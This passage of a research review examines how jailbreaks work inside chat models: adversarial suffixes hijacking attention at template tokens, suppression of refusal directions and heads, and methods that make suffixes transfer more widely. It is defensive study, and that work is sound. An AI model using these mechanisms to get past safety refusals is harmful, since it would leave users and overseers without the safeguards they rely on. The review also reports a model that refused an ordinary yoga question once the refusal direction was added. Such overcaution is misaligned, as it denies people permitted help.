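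Their experiments suggest that the answer varies by task. When they fixed all the weights to be equal, accuracy (measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1) hardly changed on two news datasets, falling from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. An attention map can't explain much about a model that does about as well with equal weights. On film reviews, however, the trained weights did contain information about which words mattered. A simpler model that looked at each word in isolation scored 0.905 when given those weights, compared with 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights that an adversarially trained model had learned.

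*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that this debate mostly concerned small classifiers with one attention mechanism. Attention is even harder to interpret in a chat model, which has hundreds of heads spread over many layers. By the upper layers, the vector at each position contains information that earlier heads copied from other tokens. A suffix comes after the harmful request, so the vectors at the suffix's positions can hold information about the request, and a head that attends to the suffix may be copying that information.

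For diagnosing a jailbreak, whether a particular attack depends on a particular path matters more than whether attention explains predictions in general. Attention knockout and activation patching can determine whether the attack depends on that path. Correlation can be enough for detection, so the prompt injection detector Attention Tracker can use attention weights without establishing causation.

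### Attention Slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, followed attention to the harmful request while GCG searched for a suffix. The three researchers, who also developed Token Highlighter, took the weights at the last token of the prompt. For each head they added up the weights on the request's tokens and divided the total by the same head's total for the request without an attack:

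$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{attention to the request in the attacked prompt}}{\text{attention to the request on its own}}$$

A rate of 1 means that the attack left the head's attention to the request unchanged.

Almost any added text will lower this rate, because the new tokens take a share of a fixed total. In a 20-token prompt where every token gets the same weight, a ten-token request receives 50% of the attention. If someone appends 60 tokens with the same weight, the request receives 10/80, or 12.5%, and the attention rate is 12.5/50, or 0.25. Harmless text, such as a weather forecast, could cause the same drop.

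Hu and colleagues avoided this dilution problem by keeping the suffix at 60 tokens throughout the search and comparing its first version with its last. They ran 2,000 search steps for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The median attention rate over all layers and heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 on Gemma2-9B, and it also fell on the other three models. Dilution may explain the earlier drop from 1 to 0.8 when the initial suffix was added, but the suffix's length stayed constant after that, so its content caused the rest of the fall.

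The fall in attention may not have caused the model to comply. GCG's search favours suffixes that make an agreeable opening more likely, and attention to the request could fall as a side effect. The search can also lower attention to the request without producing many successful attacks. In runs with the same search settings, attention to the request fell clearly on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but GCG succeeded on 63% of requests for Qwen and only 11% for Llama.

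The measure also has two weaknesses. It ignores value vectors, so it can't show whether the request's contribution fell as much as its attention weight. And because it takes the median of ratios, a head whose attention to the request falls from 0.1% to 0.03% counts as much as one that falls from 50% to 15%, although only the second gave the request much attention to begin with.

Harmless text also loses attention during an attack. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) measured attention to a fixed 13-token stretch of the system prompt and found that wrapping harmful requests in jailbreak text lowered it from 0.383 to 0.225, which would be an attention rate of 0.59. Hu and colleagues tracked only the request, so their figures can't show whether the harmful words lost more attention than the surrounding text. The main finding of *Measuring the Wrong Thing* was that an internal harmfulness score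 ranked jailbreaks in the opposite order to their actual success, and this held after correcting for the loss of attention. A large fall in attention can therefore accompany a jailbreak effect without explaining it.

Hu and colleagues wanted to show that the same thing happens in other attacks, but many of these have no sequence of intermediate versions leading from failure to success. They created one by replacing a random 12.5%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a finished attack's tokens with the placeholder "x", and measured the attention rate and the attack success rate each time. They did this for GCG, AutoDAN's readable prompts, and prompts containing eight examples of a model complying. With fewer placeholders, the attacks succeeded more often and attention to the request fell further.

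Replacing each masked token with a placeholder roughly controls for length, but it introduces another difference. A row of x's contains nothing worth copying, so it may attract less attention than normal text. Restoring a weather forecast one word at a time might therefore lower the attention rate too. The experiment needed a comparison with harmless text of the same length, masked in the same proportions. Without it, the claim that attention slips in all these attacks is plausible but weakly supported. Eight examples is also a small number for an attack that can get stronger with more examples.

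### Blocking the path from the suffix

Ben-Tov and colleagues intervened on attention directly. They ran GCG 300 times on Gemma2-2B and included versions from intermediate steps of the search, which gave them about 1,200 suffixes of 20 tokens each. They combined these with 741 harmful requests from two public test sets to make almost 900,000 attacked prompts. Although each GCG run used only one harmful request, most suffixes succeeded on more than 2% of the 741, and the best succeeded on 20% to 60%.

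The researchers sampled 1,000 successful attacks and applied attention knockout. They selected a group of later tokens and, in every layer, set the scores for those tokens' attention to the suffix to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. Then they counted how many attacks failed. When they cut the path from the suffix to the chat template tokens, the model refused nearly all of the attacks. Cutting other paths, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the reply, only occasionally stopped an attack.

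Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the suffix works only by making the model begin its answer with "Sure", in which case the knockout would have worked only by removing that opening. They supplied the opening themselves and let the model continue. Cutting the path to the template tokens was still the most damaging knockout, and for most suffixes it stopped more than 60% of the attacks. The suffix must therefore do something through the template tokens beyond producing the first few words. Producing those words probably matters too, since more attacks survived the knockout when the opening was supplied. In a separate comparison, GCG suffixes also made requests with a supplied opening succeed more often than a meaningless suffix did.

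The knockout removes the suffix's contribution, but it also increases attention to the request. When the suffix's weights are set to zero, the remaining weights grow so that they again sum to 1. If a head had given 0.6 of its attention to the suffix, 0.1 to the request and 0.3 to everything else, the request's weight rises to 0.25. So although the knockout shows that the attack needs this path, we can't tell from it whether the suffix works by adding a signal of its own or by taking attention away from the request.

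### Restoring a failed attack

Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching to test the opposite direction. They took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one successful and one failed attack on the same request. The failed attack had either a random suffix or a GCG suffix that didn't work. They ran the failed prompt with its own suffix but replaced the attention outputs at the chat template tokens, in all layers, with those from the successful run. In most pairs, this produced a jailbreak. Extending the replacement into the reply raised the success rate slightly, with most of the gain coming from the first few generated tokens.

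This is strong evidence that a handful of formatting tokens can hold enough of the attack's effect to make a failed jailbreak succeed, which fits Leong and colleagues' finding about the template region. However, the patch copies the entire attention output at those tokens, including what the heads took from the request and from the system's formatting. Isolating the suffix's effect would require transferring only the part that came from the suffix's tokens. Patching also didn't work in every pair, so in some cases the successful attack must also have depended on something else, perhaps attention from the reply back to the prompt.

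An attention map could have suggested the same path, but it would have suggested others too. A path can carry a lot of attention even if the attack doesn't depend on it, so the researchers needed interventions to decide between them. They ran both interventions only on Gemma2-2B, so the causal evidence comes from a single small model.

### The dominance score

To measure how far a suffix takes over the template tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last of these tokens into contributions from different parts of the prompt. Let $Y$ be the whole attention output there in one layer, summed over heads, and let $Y_{\mathcal T}$ be the portion that comes from a group of tokens $\mathcal T$, such as the suffix. The dominance score of the group is

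$$\hat{D}_{\mathcal T} = \frac{\langle Y_{\mathcal T},\, Y\rangle}{\|Y\|_2^2}$$

The numerator is a dot product, so a group scores highly if its contribution is long and points the same way as the total. All the groups' scores sum to 1.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the request contributes $(1,0)$, the suffix contributes $(3,1)$, and nothing else contributes. The total is $(4,1)$, whose squared length is $4^2 + 1^2 = 17$. The request's dot product with the total is $1\times4 + 0\times1 = 4$, so its share is $4/17$, or about 24%. The suffix's dot product with the total is $3\times4 + 1\times1 = 13$, so its share is $13/17$, or about 76%.

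These shares can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the request contributed $(-1,0)$ and the suffix $(4,1)$, the total would be $(3,1)$ and the scores would be $-0.3$ and $1.3$. A negative score means that the group's contribution points partly in the opposite direction to the total. A high score doesn't show how the contribution affects the model's behavior. A suffix could dominate the attention output without affecting refusal, for example if its contribution only made the model reply in French.

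The researchers compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of text of roughly the same length, again to guard against dilution: random words or characters, irrelevant sentences, formatting instructions, forceful but harmless instructions, and hand-written jailbreak instructions. They appended each to 30 harmful requests and averaged the dominance scores over the upper half of the layers. The GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind, and the request's contribution shrank, which the researchers call hijacking. In one example, the request began to lose influence after layer 7, and the suffix took over after layer 15. The hand-written jailbreaks scored well below the GCG suffixes, so hijacking of this strength may be specific to suffixes found by search.

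A successful GCG attack still produces an answer to the specific request, so information about the request has to reach the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues don't trace how. The information could travel through the suffix's positions, which come after the request, or the model could attend to the request again after it starts writing. Either way, a low dominance score for the request at the last template token doesn't mean that the model has lost the information about the request.

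### Suffixes that work on many requests

Ben-Tov and colleagues then asked whether suffixes that hijack more strongly also work on more requests. For each of 350 suffixes, they averaged the dominance score in each layer over a set of harmful requests and compared it with the share of all 741 requests on which the suffix succeeded. The correlation was highest around layers 18 to 21 and absent in the first and last layers. At layer 20, Spearman's rank correlation was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 100 suffixes, the highest correlation in any layer was 0.62.

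A correlation of 0.55 means that dominance accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' ranking (0.55 squared is 0.30). If both quantities were roughly normally distributed, the more dominant of two randomly chosen suffixes would also be the more widely effective one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The suffixes that worked most widely all had very high dominance, but failed attacks varied a great deal, so strong hijacking seems closer to necessary than sufficient for a suffix to be widely effective. The content of a suffix's contribution presumably matters as well as its size.

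Dominance could also be a by-product of success, if a model that is about to comply attends to the suffix more. The researchers tested this by repeating the analysis using only prompts that the model refused. Suffixes that worked on many other requests still had higher dominance on these prompts. The relationship also held when they measured dominance on a single harmful request, and when they replaced the score with a summary of the largest attention weights from the template tokens to the suffix. In this case, the raw weights would have led to much the same conclusion as the full contributions, but confirming that required computing both.

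Deliberately changing the hijacking gives better evidence. Ben-Tov and colleagues had the search favour suffixes that attracted more attention from the template tokens. The average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it rose from 35.1% to 38.6%, a gain about the size of the reported error margins. Their defence, Hijacking Suppression, weakens the same path.

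### Other attacks and other components

All of Ben-Tov and colleagues' suffixes came from GCG. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, pooled successful attacks from GCG, AutoDAN, many-example prompts and PAIR, a method in which one model rewrites prompts to attack another. They worked with Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B and scored each token's contribution to a head as

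$$z_k = A_k \cdot \frac{\langle v_k,\, r\rangle - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $A_k$ is the attention weight on token $k$, $v_k$ is its value vector, and $r$ is the refusal direction translated into the head's own coordinates. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from benign prompts. A negative score means that the token lowers the head's support for refusal.

Some heads, mostly in the first few layers, supported refusal on plain harmful requests but stopped doing so under attack. Other heads, in later layers, became even more active under attack. The request's tokens contributed about equally to both groups, while the attack tokens had a median contribution of about −1.5 standard deviations in the first group and +1.5 in the second. The researchers picked the first group because its output drops under attack, so some tokens had to account for the drop, but it is informative that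 the request's tokens didn't. Dilution can't easily explain this split, because a head that merely paid less attention to the request would show a weaker contribution from the request's tokens.

To test whether the suppressed heads matter, Yin and colleagues pushed their outputs away from refusal on harmful requests without an attack. On Llama-3-8B, changing 21 of these heads raised the share of harmful answers from about 0% to 99.5%, and changing just eight raised it to 95%. Changing 21 random heads raised it to only 4%. On Llama-2-7B, changing 20 suppressed heads gave 83.7%, compared with 10.2% for random heads. Suppressing these heads is enough to produce jailbreak behaviour, although the researchers acknowledge that real attacks may also work in other ways. Their sample contained only successful attacks (378 on one model and 176 on the other, out of about 10,000 attempts), so it can't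 show whether failed attacks suppress the same heads.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied a readable attack that exploits a model's tendency to continue the text it is given. They used path patching, which copies the output of one attention head from the attacked run into the refused run, to find heads that might matter, and then switched these off one at a time. They called a head a safety head if switching it off made the attack succeed more often, and a continuation head if switching it off made the attack succeed less often. On Llama-2-7B, the attack worked on 16% of requests from one test set. Amplifying three safety heads fivefold lowered this to 4.4%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. The replies in these tests were at most 32 tokens long, which is enough to see whether a model refuses but often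 too short to see whether it gives a harmful answer.

The influential heads that Deng and colleagues identified in Llama-2-7B are in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27, much later layers than those of most of the suppressed heads that Yin and colleagues found in the same model. The difference in attacks may fully explain this, but the methods also differ. *Attributing and Exploiting Safety Vectors through Global Optimization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two interventions on four models, replacing heads' outputs with activations from harmful runs and setting them to zero, and found that they identified largely different sets of safety heads. A list of "the heads responsible for refusal" therefore needs to specify the intervention used to find them. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) applies causal analysis to components of Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 under role-play attacks,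 but nobody has yet shown that role-play templates and GCG suffixes depend on the same path.

Evidence on larger models is limited. Yin and colleagues ran only a preliminary analysis on Llama-3-70B because too few attacks succeeded for a full one. Large models have more attention heads and may have more redundant safety mechanisms, in which case blocking one path might matter less.

A bigger gap in the explanation is the role of the MLP layers. After attention has moved the suffix's information to the template tokens, the MLP layers could turn the suffix's dominance into compliance. Neither Ben-Tov and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues studied that step. Ben-Tov and colleagues also leave open which directions in the residual stream the suffix strengthens, and how those relate to the directions other researchers have linked to refusal.

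## The refusal signal inside the model and the tokens that suppress it

An adversarial suffix's dominance of the attention output at the chat template tokens doesn't explain why the model complies. The usual explanation is that the suffix weakens the refusal direction, whose strength in the residual stream tracks refusal and partly causes it. Most studies find that this direction is weaker in successful jailbreaks, but they disagree about whether the model still represents the request as harmful and whether different attacks weaken the direction in the same way.

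### Computing a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, obtained the direction by subtracting one average from another. They ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer and every chat template token. If $x_i^{(\ell)}(t)$ is the vector that prompt $t$ produces at position $i$ in layer $\ell$, the difference of means is

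$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in \text{harmful}} x_i^{(\ell)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in \text{harmless}} x_i^{(\ell)}(t)$$

Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate. The researchers used a separate set of prompts to choose the candidate that gave the most control over refusal with the least change to the model's other behaviour.

Suppose activations are two-dimensional and average $(6,3)$ on harmful prompts and $(2,0)$ on harmless ones. The difference is $(4,3)$, which has length 5, so the unit direction $\hat r$ is $(0.8, 0.6)$. A prompt's refusal signal is the dot product of its activation with $\hat r$, which is 6.6 for the harmful average and 1.6 for the harmless one. A harmful request with activation $(5,4)$ has a signal of 6.4. If a suffix moves the activation to $(2,1)$, the signal drops to 2.2, close to the harmless average.

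Arditi and colleagues tested the direction on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, so the direction is a cause of refusal and not just a correlate. With the direction added, one Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

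It is less clear what the direction represents, because the two sets of prompts differ in harmfulness as well as in whether the model refuses them. The subtraction therefore can't separate harm from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger instead. This ambiguity affects most of the later work.

### One suffix on one small model

This line of research started with an experiment in the same paper. Arditi and colleagues tested a single adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat, using 128 harmful requests that the model refused. They ran each request once unchanged, once with the adversarial suffix, and once with a new random suffix of the same length. Each time, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token.

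The similarity was high for the unchanged requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level measured for 128 harmless instructions. The random suffixes show that adding text of that length is not enough to cause the drop.

The researchers then looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. The adversarial suffix sharply reduced these contributions and shifted the heads' attention from the request to the suffix. This resembles the hijacking that Ben-Tov and colleagues later measured with many more suffixes.

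Comparing a working suffix with random ones can't show whether the weaker refusal signal caused the model to comply. The model complied when given the working suffix and refused when given the random ones, so any quantity that tracks refusal had to differ. Arditi and colleagues say that their analysis covers only one model and one suffix and isn't a full explanation.

### Which suffixes work on other requests

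*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* tests on a much larger scale whether the size of the drop predicts which suffixes transfer, meaning that they also work on requests they weren't optimized for. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave them 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. They tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, or 990,000 combinations per model. Some suffixes failed on the request they came from but worked on others.

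For each combination, the researchers measured how far the suffix pushed the activation away from refusal:

$$\text{push} = \langle a_{\text{request}},\, \hat r\rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}},\, \hat r\rangle$$

They also measured the orthogonal shift, which is how far the activation moved at right angles to the refusal direction. In the two-dimensional example, the push is $6.4 - 2.2 = 4.2$ and the orthogonal shift is 0.6. Ball and colleagues don't scale the direction to unit length, which only multiplies every push on a given model by the same constant. Third, they measured how strong the request's refusal signal was before the attack.

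A regression for each model included all three measures. A larger push was associated with more success on all four models. On Qwen2.5-3B, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 when the other measures were at their averages, which would turn a 5% chance into about 53%. On Llama 3.2 1B, it multiplied the odds by about 2.9. The orthogonal shift mattered less and lowered the odds on two of the models. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation in success.

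| Model | Effect of push | Effect of the request's own refusal signal | Variation explained by all the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.05 | −1.29 | 69% |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.61 | −1.38 | 59% |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.45 | −4.85 | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.06 | −0.18 (not significant) | 19% |

The effects in the table are changes in log-odds per standard deviation. Vicuna is the exception to the pattern because the request's own refusal signal had a larger effect than the push. Part of this effect may come from harmful requests that Vicuna answers without any attack, since the number of combinations implies that the regression included them.

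These results extend the 2024 finding far beyond a single suffix, but they don't settle whether weakening the refusal signal causes attacks to succeed. The researchers measured the push just before the model replied, on the same combinations whose success they were predicting. A model that is about to comply should have a weak refusal signal however the attack worked. Ben-Tov and colleagues partly avoided this problem by checking that their dominance scores still predicted transfer when they used only prompts the model refused. A similar check here would show whether suffixes that transfer widely weaken the signal even when they fail.

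### Does the model still register harm?

A weak refusal signal during a jailbreak can be explained in two ways. The attack may keep the model from representing a harmful request as harmful. Or the model may still represent the request as harmful, but the attack stops that representation from triggering a refusal. The distinction matters to defenders because a monitor can read the harm signal only in the second case.

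Early evidence suggested that the signal survives jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues (2023) found that Vicuna still distinguished harmful from harmless instructions during effective jailbreaks, but they tested only two types of attack. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 types with 352 harmful prompts on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built a harmfulness direction from the average difference in activations between harmful questions and harmless rewrites that kept most of the same words. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks made activations at the end of the prompt clearly less similar to this direction. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

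The study found no clear relationship between how much an attack lowers the harmfulness signal and how often it succeeds, though we would expect one if jailbreaks succeed by hiding harm. An attack that places the request among poetry-writing tasks was one of the two that lowered the signal most, yet it succeeded on only 33% of prompts on Vicuna 13B. A role-play attack lowered the signal much less on Qwen 14B and succeeded on 97% of prompts. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* later found a ranking that ran opposite to success rates.

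These experiments also may not have measured harm at all. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery computed their harmfulness direction in almost the same way as Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction, at the same part of the prompt. To validate it, they showed that adding the direction made models refuse harmless questions, but a refusal direction does the same. A drop along it might therefore reflect a weaker representation of harm or only a weaker refusal signal. When Ball and colleagues instead averaged over all the tokens of the instruction, which should capture more of the content and less of the decision to refuse, the drop became smaller on three of the four models. This is some evidence that part of the original drop reflected refusal.

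### Separating harm features from refusal features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to separate refusal from harm. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for features that influence refusal, repeating the search for seven categories of harm. They classified features found in every category as refusal features (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and features found in only some categories as harm features.

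An intervention supports this division. When the researchers suppressed the harm features, the refusal features weakened by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing 100 times as many random features weakened them by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Suppressing the harm features also lowered the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the usual start of a refusal, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. In both models, representations of specific harms feed into a more general refusal signal.

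Yeo and colleagues then studied harmful requests rephrased to look innocent. They had GPT-4o turn each one back into an openly harmful request and kept only the pairs in which the model refused the open version. The table gives the drop in each group of features from the open version to the disguised one.

| Features | Gemma, successful jailbreaks | Gemma, failed jailbreaks | Llama, successful jailbreaks | Llama, failed jailbreaks |
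|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal features | 73% | 18% | 40% | 10% |
| Harm features | 49% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

The drop in refusal features during successful jailbreaks isn't surprising, since the researchers selected prompt pairs in which the model refused one version and answered the other. The harm features are more informative. In Llama they barely weakened, which is consistent with the model detecting harm but failing to refuse. In Gemma they lost about half their strength, so the disguise seems to have hidden some of the harm as well.

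The researchers searched only the ten features in each layer most closely aligned with the refusal direction. This search would miss any feature that represents harm but is unrelated to that direction, so the harm signal that survives a jailbreak may be larger than the table shows.

The same study comes close to tracing the loss of refusal to individual words. GCG didn't work on either model, so Yeo and colleagues used readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire, and measured the refusal features after each added word. In one example on Gemma, a single framing word greatly weakened these features, and also suppressing the harm features after that word made much less difference. The researchers conclude that such words affect the refusal features in a similar way to suppressing the harm features. Another possible explanation is that less refusal signal may have been left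 to suppress. The complete suffixes weakened the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama, where the most influential words were also harder to interpret.

The paper's probe result may add little to the evidence that Llama still registers harm. The probe, trained on the model's full activations, classed about 97% of successful jailbreaks with openly harmful requests. But the study's random control classed about 99% of them the same way, so the probe may have been labelling almost everything as harmful.

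### Different attacks, different heads

Perhaps no single explanation fits every attack. He, Wang and colleagues compared seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models in *JailbreakScope*. They trained probes to separate plain harmful prompts from safe ones and applied them to jailbreaks. In the early layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. In the late layers of Llama-2-7B, they still classified some attacks as safe, including DeepInception, which wraps the request in fiction, but they classified prompts from PAIR and AutoDAN as harmful.

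The early-layer result is weak evidence that jailbreaks hide harm. On Llama-2-7B, the probes became accurate only from around layer 10, about where the "safe" readings end. The probes were also trained only on plain harmful and plain safe prompts, so they had to put a long jailbreak in one of those two classes even if it resembled neither. The late-layer results are more convincing because the same probes classified different attacks differently.

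He and colleagues also looked for the attention heads whose outputs most directly favour refusing or agreeing. In Llama-2-7B they found a refusal head in layer 21 and an agreement head in layer 26. They scaled each head's activity so that the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful requests and the agreement head scores 1 on safe ones.

| Prompt | Agreement head, Llama-2-7B | Refusal head, Llama-2-7B | Refusal head, Vicuna-7B |
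|---|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 1.00 | −0.08 | 0.43 |
| Harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| GPTFuzz (evolves prompts automatically) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that every attack suppresses the refusal head and strengthens the agreement head. On Llama-2-7B, GCG and PAIR activated the agreement head but left the refusal head fully active. GPTFuzz suppressed the refusal head but had little effect on the agreement head. The pattern also depends on the model, since GPTFuzz had no effect on Vicuna's refusal head.

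The GCG row can be consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding that a suffix suppressed the main refusal heads in Qwen 1.8B, because the refusal direction collects contributions from many components and can weaken while one head stays active. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that the push away from refusal predicted the success of GCG suffixes on Llama-2-7B. Still, someone monitoring only that one head in layer 21 would see nothing unusual during a GCG attack.

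AutoDAN's row looks much like that of a plain harmful request, partly because of when He and colleagues measured. Some jailbroken replies begin with a refusal and then answer anyway. In an AutoDAN example the researchers followed token by token, the refusal head was strongly active during the opening words, then faded before the harmful content began. Attribution aimed at the first word would therefore explain the refusal but not why the model went on to answer.

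Across individual prompts, the change in the two types of head correlated with the probe's "safe" reading at 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the model. He and colleagues treat this correlation as a link between two levels of explanation. Some of it probably arises because the probe reads from the residual stream, which attention heads write to.

He and colleagues also cite Kirch and colleagues (2025), *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, as evidence that attacks differ. Kirch and colleagues found that jailbreaks share a shift along a linear safety direction, but that different types also produce distinct activation patterns.

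The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, who computed a "jailbreak vector" for each attack type by averaging the changes in activations that the attack produces. Vectors from very different attacks mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The researchers then subtracted one attack's vector from the activations during successful jailbreaks of various types. On average across types, 0% to 14% of the jailbreaks still worked, depending on the vector and the model. When the researchers subtracted a random vector of the same length instead, 57% to 71% still worked.

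This shows that the attacks have something in common, but they may share only the end state. If every jailbreak vector includes a movement away from refusal, subtracting any of them adds refusal back, just as adding the refusal direction made Gemma decline a question about yoga. Restoring refusal would stop an attack regardless of which heads it used. Together with the differences between heads, this suggests that attacks produce a similarly weak refusal signal in several different ways.

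### Compromised and robust heads

To find the heads that attacks suppress and the heads that attacks make more active, Yin and colleagues started from the refusal direction in a middle layer (12 in Llama-3-8B and 14 in Llama-2-7B) and worked backwards. If a linear map $W$ turns $x$ into $y$, then

$$\langle y, r\rangle = \langle Wx, r\rangle = \langle x, W^\top r\rangle$$

so $W^\top r$ is the direction in the input that produces $r$ in the output. An attention head copies information through two such maps, a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$. For each head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the researchers computed

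$$r_v^{(\ell,h)} = \big(W_O^{(\ell,h)}\big)^\top r^{(\ell)}, \qquad r^{(\ell-1)} = \sum_h \big(W_V^{(\ell,h)}\big)^\top r_v^{(\ell,h)}$$

and repeated this down to the first layer. The vector $r_v$ is the refusal direction in the head's own coordinates. The dot product of $r_v$ with the head's output at the end of the prompt gives the head's refusal score.

This projection is approximate. It ignores normalisation and the MLP layers, and the sum that defines $r^{(\ell-1)}$ includes only paths through attention heads. The sum omits the direct path through the residual stream, which carries each layer's output forward unchanged, so that a head in layer 1 can contribute directly to layer 12. This omission makes the scores least certain for the earliest heads.

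Yin and colleagues then compared each head's scores on benign prompts, refused harmful requests and successful attacks. They used the overlap between two distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$\text{overlap} = \int \min\big(p_1(s),\, p_2(s)\big)\, ds$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. They kept heads whose scores on harmful and benign prompts overlapped by less than 0.5. Among these, heads whose scores also changed clearly under attack fell into two groups. Compromised heads had lower scores under attack than on the plain harmful request, and robust heads had higher scores. (The paper calls them "adversarially compromised" and "safety-aligned" heads.)

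| Model | Heads examined | Stable under attack | Compromised | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |

More than 60% of the compromised heads are in layers 0 to 3, while most of the robust ones are in layers 5 to 12. The size of the groups depends heavily on the cut-off. In Llama-3-8B, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves seven compromised heads, and raising it to 0.6 gives 45. The ranking of heads by overlap is more stable and barely changes when the researchers moderately adjust how they smooth the distributions.

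The token contributions $z_k$ given earlier add up to the head's score, so the researchers could total them separately for the request and for the attack template:

$$C_{\text{request}} = \sum_{k \in \text{request}} z_k, \qquad C_{\text{attack}} = \sum_{k \in \text{attack}} z_k$$

The medians of about −1.5 and +1.5 reported earlier are for $C_{\text{attack}}$. For $C_{\text{request}}$, the medians in both groups were within 0.15 of zero.

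The researchers chose both groups of heads by how the heads' scores changed under attack, so only the split between the request's tokens and the attack tokens is new evidence. A stronger test would choose the heads using one kind of attack and measure them on another.

The near-zero contribution from the request can also be read in more than one way. Yin and colleagues take it to mean that attacks do not change the model's representation of harm. But both groups distinguished harmful requests from benign ones before the attack, so something in those requests must have affected them. The attack may therefore have displaced the request's contribution as well as adding a signal of its own. Comparing the request's contribution with and without the attack would help settle this.

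The sample is also small, with 176 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and 378 on Llama-2-7B, and it pools four attack methods. If most of the attacks came from one method, the medians mainly describe that method. This matters because *JailbreakScope* gives good reason to expect methods to differ.

The evidence that the robust heads preserve the harm signal is weaker than their name suggests. When Yin and colleagues removed these heads' contribution during attacks, the mean absolute activation of heads in the middle layers fell by only 14% in Llama-3-8B and 18% in Llama-2-7B, so more than four-fifths of the activity must have come from elsewhere. The attacks themselves had already reduced this activation by about 28% and 44%, compared with plain harmful requests. Absolute activation also ignores sign, so a head that strongly suppresses refusal counts as much as one that strongly promotes it.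 Some signal clearly persists, since the researchers built a working detector from these signals, but the detector uses a wider set of components than the robust heads.

### Sufficient causes and actual causes

Suppressing eight compromised heads was enough to make Llama-3-8B comply with 95% of harmful requests, without any attack in the prompt. This result doesn't establish that real attacks succeed by suppressing these heads, and Yin and colleagues don't claim it does.

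Suppressing one group of heads can be enough to make a model comply, even if a real attack succeeds mainly by suppressing another group. Suppose a hypothetical model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 5, and that on a harmful request the early heads and the later heads each contribute 4, for a total of 8. If an experimenter forces the early heads down to −4, the total falls to 0 and the model complies. Now suppose an attack lowers the early heads from 4 to 3 and the later heads from 4 to 1. The total is 4, so the model complies again. Restoring the early heads to 4 raises the total only to 5, which isn't enough for a refusal. Restoring the later heads instead raises it to 7 and the model refuses, so this attack depended on suppressing the later heads.

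Researchers could test whether real attacks work through these heads by running a successful jailbreak, restoring the compromised heads to their activity on the plain request, and checking whether the model refuses. They would also need to compare how much the attack and the experiment each change the heads' activity, since an artificial change can be much larger than any a prompt produces. Erasing the refusal direction from the whole model is also enough to make it comply, so a successful intervention on one component can't rule out a role for the others.

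Redundancy makes these tests harder to interpret. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for sparse autoencoder features whose removal makes the model answer a harmful request. Many of the features they found (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma) were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter.

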